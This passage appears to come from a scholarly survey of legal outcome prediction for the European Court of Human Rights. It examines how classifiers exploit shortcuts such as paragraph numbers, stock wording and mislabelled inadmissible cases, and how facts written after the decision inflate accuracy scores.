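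They conclude that a predictor could help a judge only if its explanations give legal reasons. The judge should assess an explanation on its content, as with a law journal article, and ignore how often the program predicts correctly. If the program outputs only "violation" in the editor's case, the judges have no reasons to examine. If it also states that the national court refused to look at the contract, they can check this against the file and consider whether it matters. Bex and Prakken thought that programs trained on the text of cases could not give such explanations. Language models now write them routinely, and Raina and colleagues had law students assess their quality.

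### A welfare benefit with known rules

It may seem that a model must have learned the rule if it is right in almost every case, because no shortcut would work that well. Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, tested this with an invented welfare benefit, since with real law nobody could be sure which rule the model should have found. The benefit helps pensioners with the cost of visiting their spouse in hospital. Applicants must meet six conditions:

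- They are of pensionable age, which is 60 for women and 65 for men.
- They have paid contributions in at least four of the last five relevant years.
- They are married to the patient.
- They are not absent from the UK.
- They have no more than £3,000 in capital.
- They live within 50 miles of the hospital if the patient is staying there, or further away if the patient is an out-patient.

Bench-Capon generated 2,400 cases, half of them eligible, and added 52 irrelevant facts to each. He trained three small neural networks on these cases and tested them on 2,000 new ones. The networks classified between 98.75 and 99.25 percent of the new cases correctly.

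He then created applicants who met every condition except possibly the one about age, and varied only their age and sex. Two of the networks approved applicants of any age, including small children. The third took some account of age but approved people who were much too young, and it put the age difference between men and women at 15 years instead of five. All three ignored the condition about distance.

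The networks could ignore two conditions and still score 99 percent because most ineligible applicants in the data failed several conditions at once. Bench-Capon designed 200 of the 1,200 ineligible cases to fail each condition and generated the other facts at random. A network that checked only whether the applicant was married to the patient would reject the 200 cases designed to fail that condition, and about half of the other 1,000, which happened to fail it too. His calculation can be written as a formula for a network that applies *k* of the six conditions correctly and ignores the rest:

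$$\text{ineligible applicants approved} = 1200 \times \frac{6-k}{6} \times \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{k}$$

The middle fraction is the share of ineligible cases designed to fail a condition that the network ignores. The last term is the chance that such an applicant happens to meet every condition the network does apply. A network that applies four conditions would approve 25 ineligible applicants in 2,400 cases, an accuracy of 99 percent.

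When Bench-Capon tested the networks on data in which each ineligible applicant failed only one condition, their accuracy fell to between 72 and 77 percent. He then trained new networks on such data, and these took account of both age and distance, although they still approved women from about 45 and men from about 50. The simplest network scored 99.25 percent on the original test both before and after the change in training data, even though it was applying a very different rule.

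In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) repeated the experiment with modern methods and more data. They also measured accuracy on the age and distance conditions separately, each time using applicants who met all the other conditions.

| Training data | Ordinary test | Age test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 cases | 99% | 50–53% | 50% |
| 50,000 cases | 99.8% | 60–65% | 64–67% |
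| 50,000 cases, ineligible applicants fail one condition (simplest network) | 99.6% | 98.5% | 97% |

The networks trained on 2,400 cases did no better than a program that rejected everyone, which would score 57.5 percent on the age test and 50 percent on the distance test. Using about 20 times as much data helped a little, but changing which cases were included helped far more. The networks were able to learn both conditions, since their accuracy was about 98 percent or higher on both tests when Steging and colleagues removed the other four conditions and the irrelevant facts.

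Steging and colleagues found a similar problem with real law. Under the Dutch civil code, people who cause damage may have to pay for it, but only if the act can be attributed to them, for example because they were at fault. Steging and colleagues turned the rules into ten yes-or-no facts, which gives 1,024 possible cases, and trained networks on about a third of these. The networks were right about 98 to 99 percent of the time on the ordinary test. But when the act could not be attributed to the person and everything else counted against that person, Steging and colleagues report that the networks wrongly predicted the person had to pay 87.5 percent of the time. Their accuracy figures imply a lower error rate, between about half and three-quarters, which is still a serious failure to apply the condition.

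These experiments show that a model can be right almost every time while ignoring part of the law, but not that models trained on Strasbourg judgments do this. Bench-Capon noted that people with no chance of getting a benefit tend not to apply, so real refusals might depend on only one or two conditions, as in his second set of training data. Single judges in Strasbourg likewise remove the hopeless complaints, but researchers cannot tell how much this filtering helps unless they know which legal conditions each case failed. *Taking the Law More Seriously by Investigating Design Choices in Machine Learning Prediction Research* (2023), a later paper by the same team, trained four models on the Court's cases and studied the effects of choices such as the performance measure, but did not examine justification.

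### Programs that contain the legal test

Researchers can write a legal rule into a program themselves, so that they don't have to guess which rule it has learned. Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023), in *Explainable AI Tools for Legal Reasoning about Cases*, did this for Article 6, using the Court's guidance for lawyers. Their program is a tree in which the verdict depends on several issues, each issue on several factors, and the factors on the user's answers to questions such as whether the state prevented the defendant from seeing a lawyer. For example, to count as fair and public, a trial must finish within a reasonable time and take place in public before an independent and impartial tribunal, among other conditions. The program prints its result at every point in the tree, so a lawyer can follow the argument from the answers to the verdict.

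The program matched the Court's decision in 29 of 30 new cases, half of which were violations. Collenette and colleagues report 97 percent accuracy over all 40 cases they tried, compared with 84 percent on Article 6 for the 2016 classifier of Aletras and colleagues. Collenette's team traced the one mistake, in *Karanović v. Bosnia and Herzegovina*, to a single factor they had entered wrongly. A text classifier's mistake would be very hard to trace in this way.

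But the comparison with the classifier is unfair, because Collenette and colleagues took the factors by hand from published judgments, in which the judges had already settled them. Medvedeva and McBride object that only a judge can answer the program's questions with authority, so the user has to supply part of the decision before the program can "predict" it. A similar program for Article 10 might ask the user whether a milder measure would have protected the mayor, and answering that is much of the judge's work.

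Collenette and colleagues point out that a text classifier also needs somebody to write a description of the case, and that answering their program's questions takes no more effort. That is a good reply to a complaint about effort, but deciding whether a national court gave sufficient reasons is a different task from writing that it refused to look at the contract. The program does not help with that decision, and Collenette and colleagues acknowledge that it gives no guidance on answering its questions. Its 97 percent accuracy shows that the rules in the tree nearly always lead from the right legal findings to the right verdict.

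They also built a tool that advises whether a complaint is admissible and asked 14 lawyers to try it. Most agreed that its explanations justified its advice. This is closer to the kind of evidence that Bex and Prakken ask for, although they also want experiments that test whether such tools improve decisions.

### What a discriminating test would require

The third premise, that scores cannot show whether a predictor uses the legal grounds, is true of the 99 percent scores in the welfare experiments but not of the scores of about 50 percent on the age and distance tests. Those are also scores for predicting outcomes, and they show which conditions the networks had not learned. Predicting outcomes can therefore test whether a model has learned a rule if the test cases separate the rule from the features that usually accompany it.

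Steging and colleagues propose a method for this. Researchers first check that a model is accurate on ordinary cases. They then use expert knowledge of the law to write test cases for particular conditions, and compare the model's answers with the correct ones. For the Court's cases, they could start with the version of the editor's case that the state wins, in which the editor invented the cousin and had to print a correction and pay €200, and then change one fact at a time.

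| Change to the case | Correct outcome |
|---|---|
| None | No violation |
| No national law allowed the court to order the payment | Violation |
| The court ordered the payment to punish the weekly for supporting the opposition | Violation |
| The town is in another country with the same law | No violation |
| The facts section is twice as long but adds nothing relevant | No violation |

The test needs both kinds of change, because a model that outputs "violation" whenever something is different would get the second and third rows right but fail the last two. Researchers should also report the results for each condition separately, since a good average can hide failure on one of them, as with the Dutch networks. The cases have to be new to the model, and their writers must avoid adding cues of their own, such as a harsher tone whenever the state is in the wrong.

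Researchers have built tests for language models in which the rules are known. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025) describes a program that generates puzzles about conflicting witness testimony, and the models of the time often failed even simple ones. In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, Zhang and Gray (2025) gave reasoning models pairs of cases to compare. The models did well on the most basic task but scored only 11 to 34 percent on the hardest, which combined several steps to judge whether a difference between the cases was significant. Newer models are much more capable, so these scores are weak evidence of what models can do now, but researchers could use the same designs to test them.

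Passing such a test on the Court's law would be good evidence that a model's predictions depend on the legally relevant facts. It would not show that the model accepts the rule as a standard in Hart's sense, and a bare "violation" would still give the mayor no reasons. But a model can learn the rule without accepting it as a standard or giving reasons.

A test for proportionality is harder to write because the correct outcome is often in dispute. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, another chapter of his book, Hart explains that nobody disputes how a general term applies to familiar cases, but in less familiar ones there are reasons on both sides and somebody has to choose. If the editor had to pay €2,000 for a story that was partly true, lawyers might reasonably disagree about whether this violated Article 10. They would still agree that, other things being equal, a payment of €15,000 is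 harder to justify than one of €200. Researchers could therefore raise the payment step by step and check that the model's estimated probability of a violation never falls.

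## Formulaic wording and mislabelled cases

Santosh and colleagues trained a model to predict whether the Court had found any violation in real cases, and it reached a macro-F1 of about 81 out of 100. When they deleted the paragraph numbers from the test cases, the same model scored 51. Paragraph numbers have no bearing on whether a state violated someone's rights, but they helped the model because of how Chalkidis and colleagues had compiled their 2019 dataset.

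### How inadmissible cases became "non-violations"

The 2019 dataset labels a case "violation" if the Court found a breach of at least one article, and "non-violation" otherwise. The "non-violation" label therefore covers both applicants who lost on the merits and applicants who missed a deadline. A prisoner who complained of being beaten by guards but applied a year late would count as a non-violation, although no judge had considered whether the beating happened. Santosh and colleagues found that 2,608 of the 3,549 training cases labelled "non-violation" were inadmissible.

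A full judgment introduces the applicant and their lawyer in the procedure section, which takes up the first few numbered paragraphs before the facts. When the Court declares a complaint inadmissible, the facts section nearly always opens with a stock sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer. Chalkidis and colleagues kept only the facts section of each document, so this introduction was removed from the judgments but stayed in the inadmissible cases. The paragraph numbers also started higher in the judgments.

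| Training cases | "Violation" | "Non-violation" |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 3,551 | 3,549 |
| Inadmissible cases | 0 | 2,608 |
| Average first paragraph number | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| Cases containing the word "represented" | 17% | 68% |
| Average length in sentences | 55 | 35 |

A program could use just one of these cues and be right on about 75 percent of the training cases. It would predict "non-violation" whenever the text contained "represented" and "violation" whenever it didn't. It would decide the editor's case by checking whether the facts mention that the editor had a lawyer.

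The stock sentence and the paragraph numbers are surface cues. They are also leakage, because a document gets the format of a judgment or an inadmissibility decision only after the Court has decided what to do with the complaint.

### Testing without the paragraph numbers

A score of 51 is close to the 49 that Chalkidis and colleagues report for random guessing on this test set. The model clearly depended on the paragraph numbers, which a lawyer would not need to understand who should win. But the drop may exaggerate this dependence, because the model had hardly ever seen a long text without numbered paragraphs. Some inadmissible cases are so short that they have none, so the model may have treated missing numbers as a sign of inadmissibility and labelled far too many cases "non-violation".

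Santosh and colleagues then trained a new model on cases without the numbers, and it scored 82.7, slightly more than the original. The rest of the text was therefore enough to predict the labels equally well. The information it provided may not be legally relevant, since the new model could still use the stock sentence and the length of the text. When the researchers inserted the word "represented" into the facts of a case in which the Court had found a violation, the prediction could change to "non-violation". They do not report how often this happened, but a model that weighed the facts as a lawyer does should never change its answer because of that word.

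This also weakens the evidence from the 2019 experiment in which Chalkidis and colleagues replaced names with tags and the models' scores fell by only a point or two. Replacing the lawyer's name with a tag leaves the word "represented" and the paragraph numbers in place. The experiment showed that the models could manage without names, but much stronger cues remained in the text.

### Finding the cues and training against them

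Paragraph numbers are easy to delete, but a text's length can't be removed, and clues to the respondent state can appear throughout the text. Santosh and colleagues therefore developed a method for finding such cues and reducing a model's reliance on them.

They started with decision trees, simple models that sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. Each question was whether the text contained a certain word, and each case went through at most three questions. The researchers trained a tree, removed its words from the texts, and repeated this several times. In predicting whether there was any violation, the first trees scored nearly as well as the BERT-type models, and performance fell steeply only after the fifth round. Many words were therefore predictive, and deleting only the best few would have left others that a model could use.

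To avoid collecting words that predict the outcome only by accident, the researchers gave each word *t* a score for each outcome *y*:

$$\text{score}(t,y) = p(t,y) \times \log\frac{p(t \mid y)}{p(t)}$$

The logarithm is large if the word is much more common in cases with that outcome than in cases generally. The first factor measures how often the word and the outcome occur together. A word that appears in only two cases, both violations, has a large logarithm but a very small first factor, so its score is low.

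Oana Ichim, one of the authors and an expert on the Court, sorted the words into legally relevant and spurious ones. For predicting whether there was any violation, the spurious words were "represented", "national", "mr", "summarised", "practising", "lawyer", "agent" and "paragraph", most of which could come from the opening of an inadmissibility decision.

Her choices for the other tasks are more debatable. She counted a word as relevant only if it could form part of legal reasoning on its own. She didn't count "religious" because the word alone doesn't convey what the right to religious freedom requires. One of the lists of spurious words also included "arrested" and "detained". But the Court often needs to know whether someone was detained, so training a model to ignore these words could remove relevant information along with the cues.

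The last step was adversarial training, in which parts of a model learn with opposing goals. The model has a feature extractor *F*, which turns the facts *x* into a list of numbers, and a classifier *C*, which predicts the outcome from those numbers. Santosh and colleagues added three discriminators, which are further classifiers that use the same numbers. One predicts the respondent state, another predicts how long the text is, and the third predicts which of the spurious words it contains. Each discriminator *D*ₖ learns to predict its cue as well as possible:

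$$\min_{D_k}\; \text{cue loss}_k, \qquad \text{where cue loss}_k = L\big(y_k,\, D_k(F(x))\big)$$

The extractor and the classifier have a different objective:

$$\min_{F,\,C}\; \Big[\, \text{outcome loss} - \sum_k \lambda_k \times \text{cue loss}_k \,\Big], \qquad \text{where outcome loss} = L\big(y_c,\, C(F(x))\big)$$

- *L* is the loss, a number that is higher the worse a prediction is.
- *y*꜀ is the correct outcome, so the first term is low when the model predicts the outcome well.
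- *y*ₖ is the true value of cue *k*, for example "Hungary" for the respondent state. The sum measures how badly the discriminators do. Because the formula subtracts it, the total is lower when the cues are hard to recover from the extractor's numbers.
- *λ*ₖ sets how much hiding cue *k* counts compared with predicting the outcome. If it is zero, the cue has no effect on how the extractor learns.

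Suppose one of the extractor's numbers is usually high for Hungarian cases. The discriminator for the state will learn to use it, and training will then change the extractor to make that number less typical of Hungary. If the number is also very useful for predicting the outcome, the first term opposes this change, and the result depends on *λ*ₖ.

A gradient reversal layer lets all the parts learn at the same time. Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. The layer passes the extractor's output to a discriminator unchanged, but multiplies the gradient that comes back by a negative number. The same training step that improves the discriminator therefore changes the extractor in the direction that makes the discriminator worse.

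Adversarial training reduces the information a model encodes about a cue but often leaves some behind. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, used it to stop a model that predicted the sentiment of tweets from encoding the author's race. By the end of training, the discriminator was right 49 percent of the time, no better than chance. But a fresh classifier of the same design, trained on the model's internal representations, was right 56 percent of the time, compared with 64.5 percent without adversarial training. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports the same pattern in another field. Santosh and colleagues do not report a check with a fresh classifier, so their corrected model may still encode the respondent state to some extent.

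### Agreement with expert-marked paragraphs

The corrected model scored 81.5 on predicting any violation, almost the same as the original. This seems to support the legal-pattern reading, under which removing cues should make little difference. But the model could instead have switched to cues that nobody had identified, and Santosh and colleagues suspect that it did, at least in part. They therefore also checked which paragraphs the predictions depended on.

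Ichim marked the paragraphs that pointed to a violation in 50 cases, which the researchers used for the task of predicting any violation. For the task of predicting which articles the Court found violated, they used another 50 cases that an expert had marked for an earlier study. They estimated each word's contribution to a prediction with integrated gradients, a method that adds up the word's effect as the input changes step by step from a blank text to the real one, and then combined the results for each paragraph. If the expert had marked six paragraphs in a case, they took the six that contributed most to the model's prediction and calculated the percentage that the expert had also marked.

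| | Any violation (test cases) | Articles violated | Articles violated, given the allegations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 28.2 | 36.7 | 36.7 |
| Original model | 29.7 | 40.1 | 41.4 |
| Paragraph numbers removed | 31.5 | 41.9 | 41.9 |
| All corrections | 34.5 | 46.0 | 44.9 |

Random choice does fairly well because the experts marked a large share of the paragraphs, more than a third in the average case on the article tasks. The original model was barely better. On the articles violated, its advantage of 3.4 points over random choice is about equal to the standard error of its score, so it may be due to chance. The corrected model's advantage of 9.3 points is more convincing. Its improvement over the model without paragraph numbers was statistically significant on this task and on the test cases for any violation, but not when the model also received the allegations.

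Ichim chose the words that the model should ignore, so one would expect the corrected model to agree with her more. It therefore matters that the improvement also appeared on the second set of paragraphs, which were marked for another purpose in an earlier study. However, the expert in that study marked the paragraphs that supported the applicant's *allegations*, which may differ from the ones that decide whether the state violated the article.

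Ichim also rated the words highlighted for 40 cases on a scale from −2 to 2, with the two models' results in random order. After the corrections, her average rating for whether the model had picked up enough of the text to support its prediction rose from 0.15 to 0.55, and her rating for how well it avoided irrelevant words rose from 0.48 to 0.63. Both ratings remained modest, and the experts had not marked more than half of the paragraphs that the corrected model still ranked highest. Full agreement is unrealistic because experts also disagree with each other about which passages matter, a problem that *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023) examines.

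### Recognising the topic of a case

The LexGLUE dataset for predicting which articles the Court found violated contains only admissible cases, so the stock sentence is much less of a problem. But its labels have another flaw. Each article is labelled 1 if the Court found a violation and 0 if it did not. In *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction*, Valvoda and colleagues point out that 0 can mean either that the Court rejected the claim or that the applicant never made it. Article 10 is labelled 0 in the version of the editor's case that the state wins, and also in a complaint about an overcrowded prison that makes no Article 10 claim.

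A model that recognises what a case is about can get most of the zeros right and, for common articles, many of the ones. In the LexGLUE training data, the Court found a violation in 85 percent of cases where the applicant alleged a breach of the right to a fair trial, 87 percent for the protection of property, and 81 percent for the right to liberty. The rates were 63 percent for freedom of expression and 31 percent for discrimination.

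A program that identified every case alleging an unfair trial and always predicted a violation in those cases would have an F1 score of about 0.92 for Article 6, even though it could not distinguish a fair trial from an unfair one.

Santosh and colleagues deal with this problem through "hard" macro-F1, the stricter score that counts only cases in which the applicant alleged a breach of the article. They do not specify whether the score covers only the "violated" label or both labels. It presumably covers both, because the published hard scores are lower than the ordinary ones. Leaving out the other cases can only reduce the number of false alarms, so it could not lower a score for "violated" alone. If the hard score does average over both labels, the program that always outputs "violated" gets 0.46 for Article 6, the average of 0.92 for "violated" and 0 for the other label.

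The original model scored 58.8 on ordinary macro-F1 and 55.3 on the hard version. When the researchers also gave it the list of alleged articles, the ordinary score rose by more than nine points and the hard score by less than four. Santosh, Perez San Blas and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Task Dependency and Contrastive Learning for Case Outcome Classification*, similarly compared a version of their model that used its own predictions of what the applicant had alleged with one that used the real allegations.

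| | Ordinary macro-F1 | Hard macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted allegations | 63.9 | 59.3 |
| Real allegations | 78.9 | 66.6 |

Giving the model the real allegations added 15 points to its ordinary score but only seven to its hard one, so the ordinary score depends heavily on recognising the topic. Once the topic was known, the model was only moderately good at telling successful claims from unsuccessful ones.

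Valvoda and colleagues found an even weaker result for unsuccessful claims, on which their simple model had an F1 score of 10, slightly below the 11 that random guessing would get. A model that rarely predicts failure will have a low F1 score for failures even if it ranks the claims sensibly, so this score does not show that the model was worse than chance at distinguishing the two kinds of claim. But a shortage of examples doesn't explain the result, because the dataset had 1,197 failed claims and 1,031 successful ones for Article 13, the right to an effective remedy, and the simple models did not correctly identify a single failure.

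One of the cases they discuss is *Wetjen and Others v. Germany*, in which religious parents caned their children and the authorities placed the children in foster care. The parents alleged a breach of their right to family life under Article 8, and the Court found no violation. The training data included *Süss v. Germany*, in which a court had denied a divorced father access to his daughter because of the parents' quarrels. The Court found no violation there either. A lawyer would connect the two cases because the state intervened in both to protect a child. But a simple model trained to predict violations had received the same label for *Süss*, 0 for no violation, as for a case that had nothing to do with families, and it predicted the outcome of *Wetjen* incorrectly.

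Valvoda and colleagues therefore built a model that first predicts whether the applicant alleged a breach and then whether the claim succeeded. It calculates the probability of a failed claim as follows:

$$p(\text{failed}) = p(\text{alleged}) \times \big(1 - p(\text{violated} \mid \text{alleged})\big)$$

This model predicted *Wetjen* correctly, and its F1 score on failed claims was 24. However, the researchers write that its improvement did not come from learning anything about the law. Allegations and violations are both fairly easy to predict, and the formula combines those two predictions to identify failed claims.

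Adding cases that teach a model only about topics may not help it recognise failed claims either. In *Taking the Law More Seriously by Investigating Design Choices*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij trained a separate classifier for each of nine articles and predicted a violation if any of the nine did. They then added cases about other articles to each classifier's training data, labelled "non-violation". The overall score improved only because the classifiers recognised more violations. They correctly labelled 623 of the 1,761 real non-violations before the change and 622 after it.

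### An audit of the labels

Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, checked the labels in the 2019 dataset. Of the 3,549 training cases marked "non-violation", only 652 (18 percent) were true non-violations. Another 2,612 were inadmissible, close to the number Santosh and colleagues had counted, and 24 were partly inadmissible, which leaves 261 cases. Some of the errors were "implicit violations", where the Court had found a violation but its conclusion did not match the keywords used for labelling. For example, a conclusion may mention only the money awarded to the applicant, which the Court would not award without a violation. The dataset that Chalkidis and other colleagues released in 2021 is much cleaner, with 726 true non-violations out of 762.

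The test set of the 2019 dataset had the same problem. It contained 1,974 violations and 1,024 supposed non-violations, of which 631 were inadmissible cases and only 382 were genuine non-violations. The table uses these counts to compare the best model of 2019 with a hypothetical program that recognises every inadmissible case and outputs "violation" for everything else. Scores are averaged over the two labels.

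| | Hypothetical program | Best 2019 model |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 91.7 | 90.4 |
| Recall | 80.8 | 79.3 |
| F1 | 83.6 | 82.0 |

The program gets all 382 genuine non-violations wrong and still beats the best model. A score of 82 on this dataset is therefore no evidence that a model can tell when a state has violated someone's rights. The similar figures do not prove that the real model worked this way, since other combinations of right and wrong answers within each group would give the same result.

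Namazov and colleagues built a new dataset to avoid these errors. They downloaded about 390,000 entries from the Court's database and kept the 89,000 that were in English and had usable records. With a lawyer's help, they then removed cases in which the Court had not fully examined the complaint, such as those it had declared inadmissible or struck off its list. They also removed cases in which the Court had found the same article both violated and not violated, which can happen when an article contains several guarantees. This left 15,221 violations and only 1,573 non-violations. For their experiments, they used all the non-violations and an equal number of violations, with a similar mix of articles and years.

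A BERT-type classifier trained on these cases reached an F1 score of 0.77, though with only 334 test cases the true score could easily be 0.04 or 0.05 higher or lower. Always answering "violation" would give a macro-F1 of about 0.33 on balanced data, so the classifier had learned something that distinguishes real violations from real non-violations. It scored 0.83 on cases about private and family life and 0.76 on fair-trial cases. Namazov and colleagues suggest that fair-trial cases are harder because they are procedurally complex.

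This is better evidence for the legal-pattern reading than any score on the 2019 dataset, because telling inadmissible cases from full judgments no longer helps. However, the researchers matched the two groups by article and year, but not by respondent state or length, so those cues could have contributed. A lawyer who reviewed the passages behind the predictions in ten cases also found most of them unconvincing. And the Court had finalised the facts sections used by the classifier along with its judgments, so the classifier may have learned how the Court describes events after deciding for the state.

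## Facts written after the decision

Knowing the result can affect which events a drafter includes, how much space they get, whose account the drafter accepts and which words the drafter uses. The invented sentences below show how a drafter might write a passage before the decision and after learning who won.

| | Before the decision | After the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The editor had a copy of the contract. The editor had also had to correct an earlier story about the mayor. | The editor had a copy of the contract. *(violation)* |
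| Emphasis | The court did not look at the contract. | The editor asked the court twice to look at the contract. It refused both times and gave no reason. *(violation)* |
| Disputed evidence | The prisoner says that guards beat him. The government says that he fell. | The prisoner fell on the stairs and broke a rib. *(no violation)* |
| Wording | The prisoner sent the medical report after the hearing. | The prisoner failed to submit the medical report in time. *(no violation)* |

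None of the sentences on the right mentions a ruling, so a search for words such as "violation" would find nothing. But "failed to" implies that the prisoner had a duty and neglected it, and a drafter is more likely to write that about the side that lost.

The legal ground for a decision can also affect what a judgment leaves out. If the Court decides the editor's case at the second step, because no national law allowed a ban on future articles, the drafter can omit the editor's documents and much of what happened in the national court. A model could then learn to associate a thin account of a newspaper's conduct with a violation. The Court does this to some extent. Pavlovski writes in *The Legal Method and Structure of the Decisions* that the Court may limit itself to the key facts it needs for its decision.

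Pavlovski also gives reasons to expect less of this in Strasbourg than in an ordinary trial court. The Court normally accepts what the national authorities found unless their findings are arbitrary or manifestly unreasonable, although it examines those findings more strictly in cases about killing or torture. When the two sides describe events differently, it is not unusual for the judgment to set out both versions. A facts section that kept both accounts of the broken rib would reveal much less about the decision than one that kept only the fall.

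*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the framing of the facts alone predicted the outcome of US court cases. The score is the chance that a model ranks a random case with one outcome above a random case with the other, so guessing scores 0.5. When judges had written the facts after a trial, the score was 0.72 for one group of cases and 0.66 for another. When the facts came from the plaintiff's complaint, the scores were only 0.57 and 0.54. The judges' hindsight would produce this pattern, but cases that reach trial also differ in other ways from cases at an early stage.

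Findings on disputed evidence are harder to judge because they give a model real information as well as a hint about the result. *Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) studied 657 Chinese civil cases. In one, a landlord sued a restaurant for unpaid rent. The restaurant produced a closure application and chat messages to show that it had left on 31 May, while the landlord said it had still not moved out on 7 July. The judge accepted the landlord's date and the claim that the restaurant owed rent for June. A model given the judge's version of the facts does not have to resolve this dispute itself.

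Liu and colleagues asked language models whether the court had supported each of the plaintiff's claims fully, partly or not at all. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was right about 55.8 percent of the claims when it had the judge's facts and 50.7 percent when it had only a list of the evidence. The gain was 11 percentage points in cases where the defendant had submitted no evidence, but only about one point where both sides had submitted some. Claude 3.5 showed a smaller difference in the same direction. Since the cases with conflicts to settle are those with evidence from both sides, the judge's facts must have helped mostly in some way other than settling conflicts, perhaps by adding details that the evidence list lacked, or through their wording.

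### The same cases before and after the decision

In a 2021 study of the Strasbourg Court, Medvedeva and colleagues compared models trained on communicated cases with models trained on the facts sections of the judgments and inadmissibility decisions that followed. They linked the documents by application number and used the same cases and labels for both sets of models. For each test year, they trained on cases that the Court had decided in earlier years, with equal numbers of violations and non-violations.

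They tried three kinds of model. The support vector machine counted phrases of one to five words. The hierarchical BERT model followed the 2019 design of Chalkidis and colleagues. LEGAL-BERT is a version of BERT pretrained on legal texts. Each cell of the table gives the macro-F1 score on final facts, then the score on communicated cases.

| Test year | Support vector machine | Hierarchical BERT | LEGAL-BERT |
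|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.75 / 0.64 | 0.82 / 0.66 | 0.82 / 0.58 |
| 2017 | 0.78 / 0.65 | 0.84 / 0.66 | 0.84 / 0.64 |
| 2018 | 0.78 / 0.66 | 0.83 / 0.67 | 0.86 / 0.64 |
| 2019 | 0.79 / 0.65 | 0.92 / 0.64 | 0.90 / 0.60 |
| 2020 | 0.62 / 0.61 | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.57 / 0.57 |

In their survey, Medvedeva and McBride cite the hierarchical model's fall from 0.92 to 0.64 in 2019, but that was its largest gap in the five years. Its gap was between 0.16 and 0.18 in the three years before, and the support vector machine's gap never exceeded 0.14. Classification was clearly easier than forecasting from 2016 to 2019, but how much easier depended on the model and the year. In each of those years, the two neural networks beat the support vector machine on final facts but had almost no advantage on communicated cases. The earlier documents apparently lacked the extra information the networks had learned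 to use.

The forecasts were still better than guesswork. On the 2019 cases, a program that always answered "violation" would have been right 58 percent of the time, with a macro-F1 of about 0.37, whereas the support vector machine was right 67 percent of the time. In 2020, when the court found violations in two-thirds of the test cases, all three forecasting models were less accurate than that program but had much higher macro-F1 scores.

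Medvedeva and colleagues tested whether the final facts were more useful only because they were longer, averaging about 2,000 words compared with 1,800 for the communicated cases. They cut text from the middle of the final facts until the lengths roughly matched, then ran the support vector machine again. It scored 0.77 for 2018 and 0.83 for 2019, compared with 0.78 and 0.79 on the uncut text. Length therefore did not explain why the final facts were more useful, and they took this to suggest that the ruling affects how the Court writes the facts.

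The 100 phrases with the largest weights averaged 2.5 words for final judgments and 1.4 words for communicated cases, where the model favoured single words and common pairs such as "public prosecutor" and "minor offences". The difference fits the hindsight reading, since stock phrases take several words while a fact such as a concussion can be mentioned in one. It would also fit any other kind of formulaic text.

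### Missing information and layout

The length check rules out only one alternative explanation. Another is that the communicated cases lack the state's account. COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, gives the same warning about JURI SAYS, an online system that forecasts the Court's judgments from such documents. In the prisoner's case, the government might send the Court a video of the fall, which would be missing from a forecast based only on the complaint.

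Watson and colleagues point out that switching to earlier documents removes leakage but can also remove legally relevant information. The drop in scores therefore combines two effects that the experiment cannot separate.

Medvedeva and colleagues see signs of the applicant's one-sided account in the results. On the 2019 communicated cases, the support vector machine had an F1 score of 0.73 for violations and 0.57 for non-violations, while on final facts the two scores were almost equal. This interpretation is reasonable, but the test set also contained more violations than non-violations, and even random guessing would produce a higher F1 score for the more common outcome.

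Another study they describe shows that information recorded before a decision can raise scores a lot. Branting and colleagues predicted whether an American bar association would investigate a complaint about a lawyer or close it. Their best score from the text of the complaints was 0.52, and it rose to 0.70 when they added the codes that intake staff had assigned to the allegations. The staff had not yet seen an outcome, but they had read the complaint and worked out what kind of misconduct it described. Some of them may also have had a view on whether the complaint deserved an investigation, so even this comparison does not perfectly isolate the value of the extra information.

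Layout is a more serious problem for the Strasbourg comparison. The "no violation" label again included some inadmissible cases. Santosh and colleagues found that the stock opening sentence and paragraph numbers identified such cases in the 2019 dataset, and Medvedeva and colleagues do not report removing them. The communicated cases could not contain any such cue, because the Court wrote them before anyone knew which complaints would end in a judgment.

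The neural networks' scores make this explanation more likely. LEGAL-BERT could read only 512 tokens, at most about a quarter of an average facts section, and the hierarchical model read only the start of each of the first eight paragraphs. Medvedeva and colleagues note that the opening paragraphs generally concern the procedure and the applicant, while the events behind the complaint tend to come later. Yet LEGAL-BERT labelled 90 percent of the 2019 cases correctly. It is hard to see how it could have done this on legal grounds from text mostly about the applicant's background. The task would be much easier if the opening showed whether the document was a judgment or an inadmissibility decision. The length check does not rule this out, because the researchers cut the middle of the text and kept the opening.

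The layout might also explain the strange results for 2020, when the advantage of final facts disappeared. Medvedeva and colleagues looked for a cause and found none, since the length and vocabulary of the cases and the mix of states were much as before. The format of at least some judgments had changed, although they write that it had stayed the same. *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks* (2025) reprints the start of an older judgment, *Prus v. Poland*, in a case that the Court communicated in 2014. The procedure section of that judgment names the lawyers for both sides, and the facts begin at paragraph 5. A judgment of October 2020 on BAILII (2020), a free online law library, has a short introduction instead. Its facts begin at paragraph 1 and include, in paragraph 2, the statement that the Polish government "were represented by their Agent".

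A judgment in the newer format therefore has low paragraph numbers and the word "represented" in its facts section, like the inadmissible cases in the older data. It also contains "agent" and "Mr", which are also on Ichim's list of spurious words for the 2019 dataset. A model that had learned these cues from older documents would treat such judgments like inadmissible cases and predict "no violation".

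The models did make this kind of mistake. The table shows the share of each outcome that they labelled correctly from final facts.

| | Violations, 2019 | Violations, 2020 | Non-violations, 2019 | Non-violations, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 68% | 46% | 95% | 93% |
| Hierarchical BERT | 93% | 38% | 92% | 92% |
| LEGAL-BERT | 90% | 40% | 90% | 90% |

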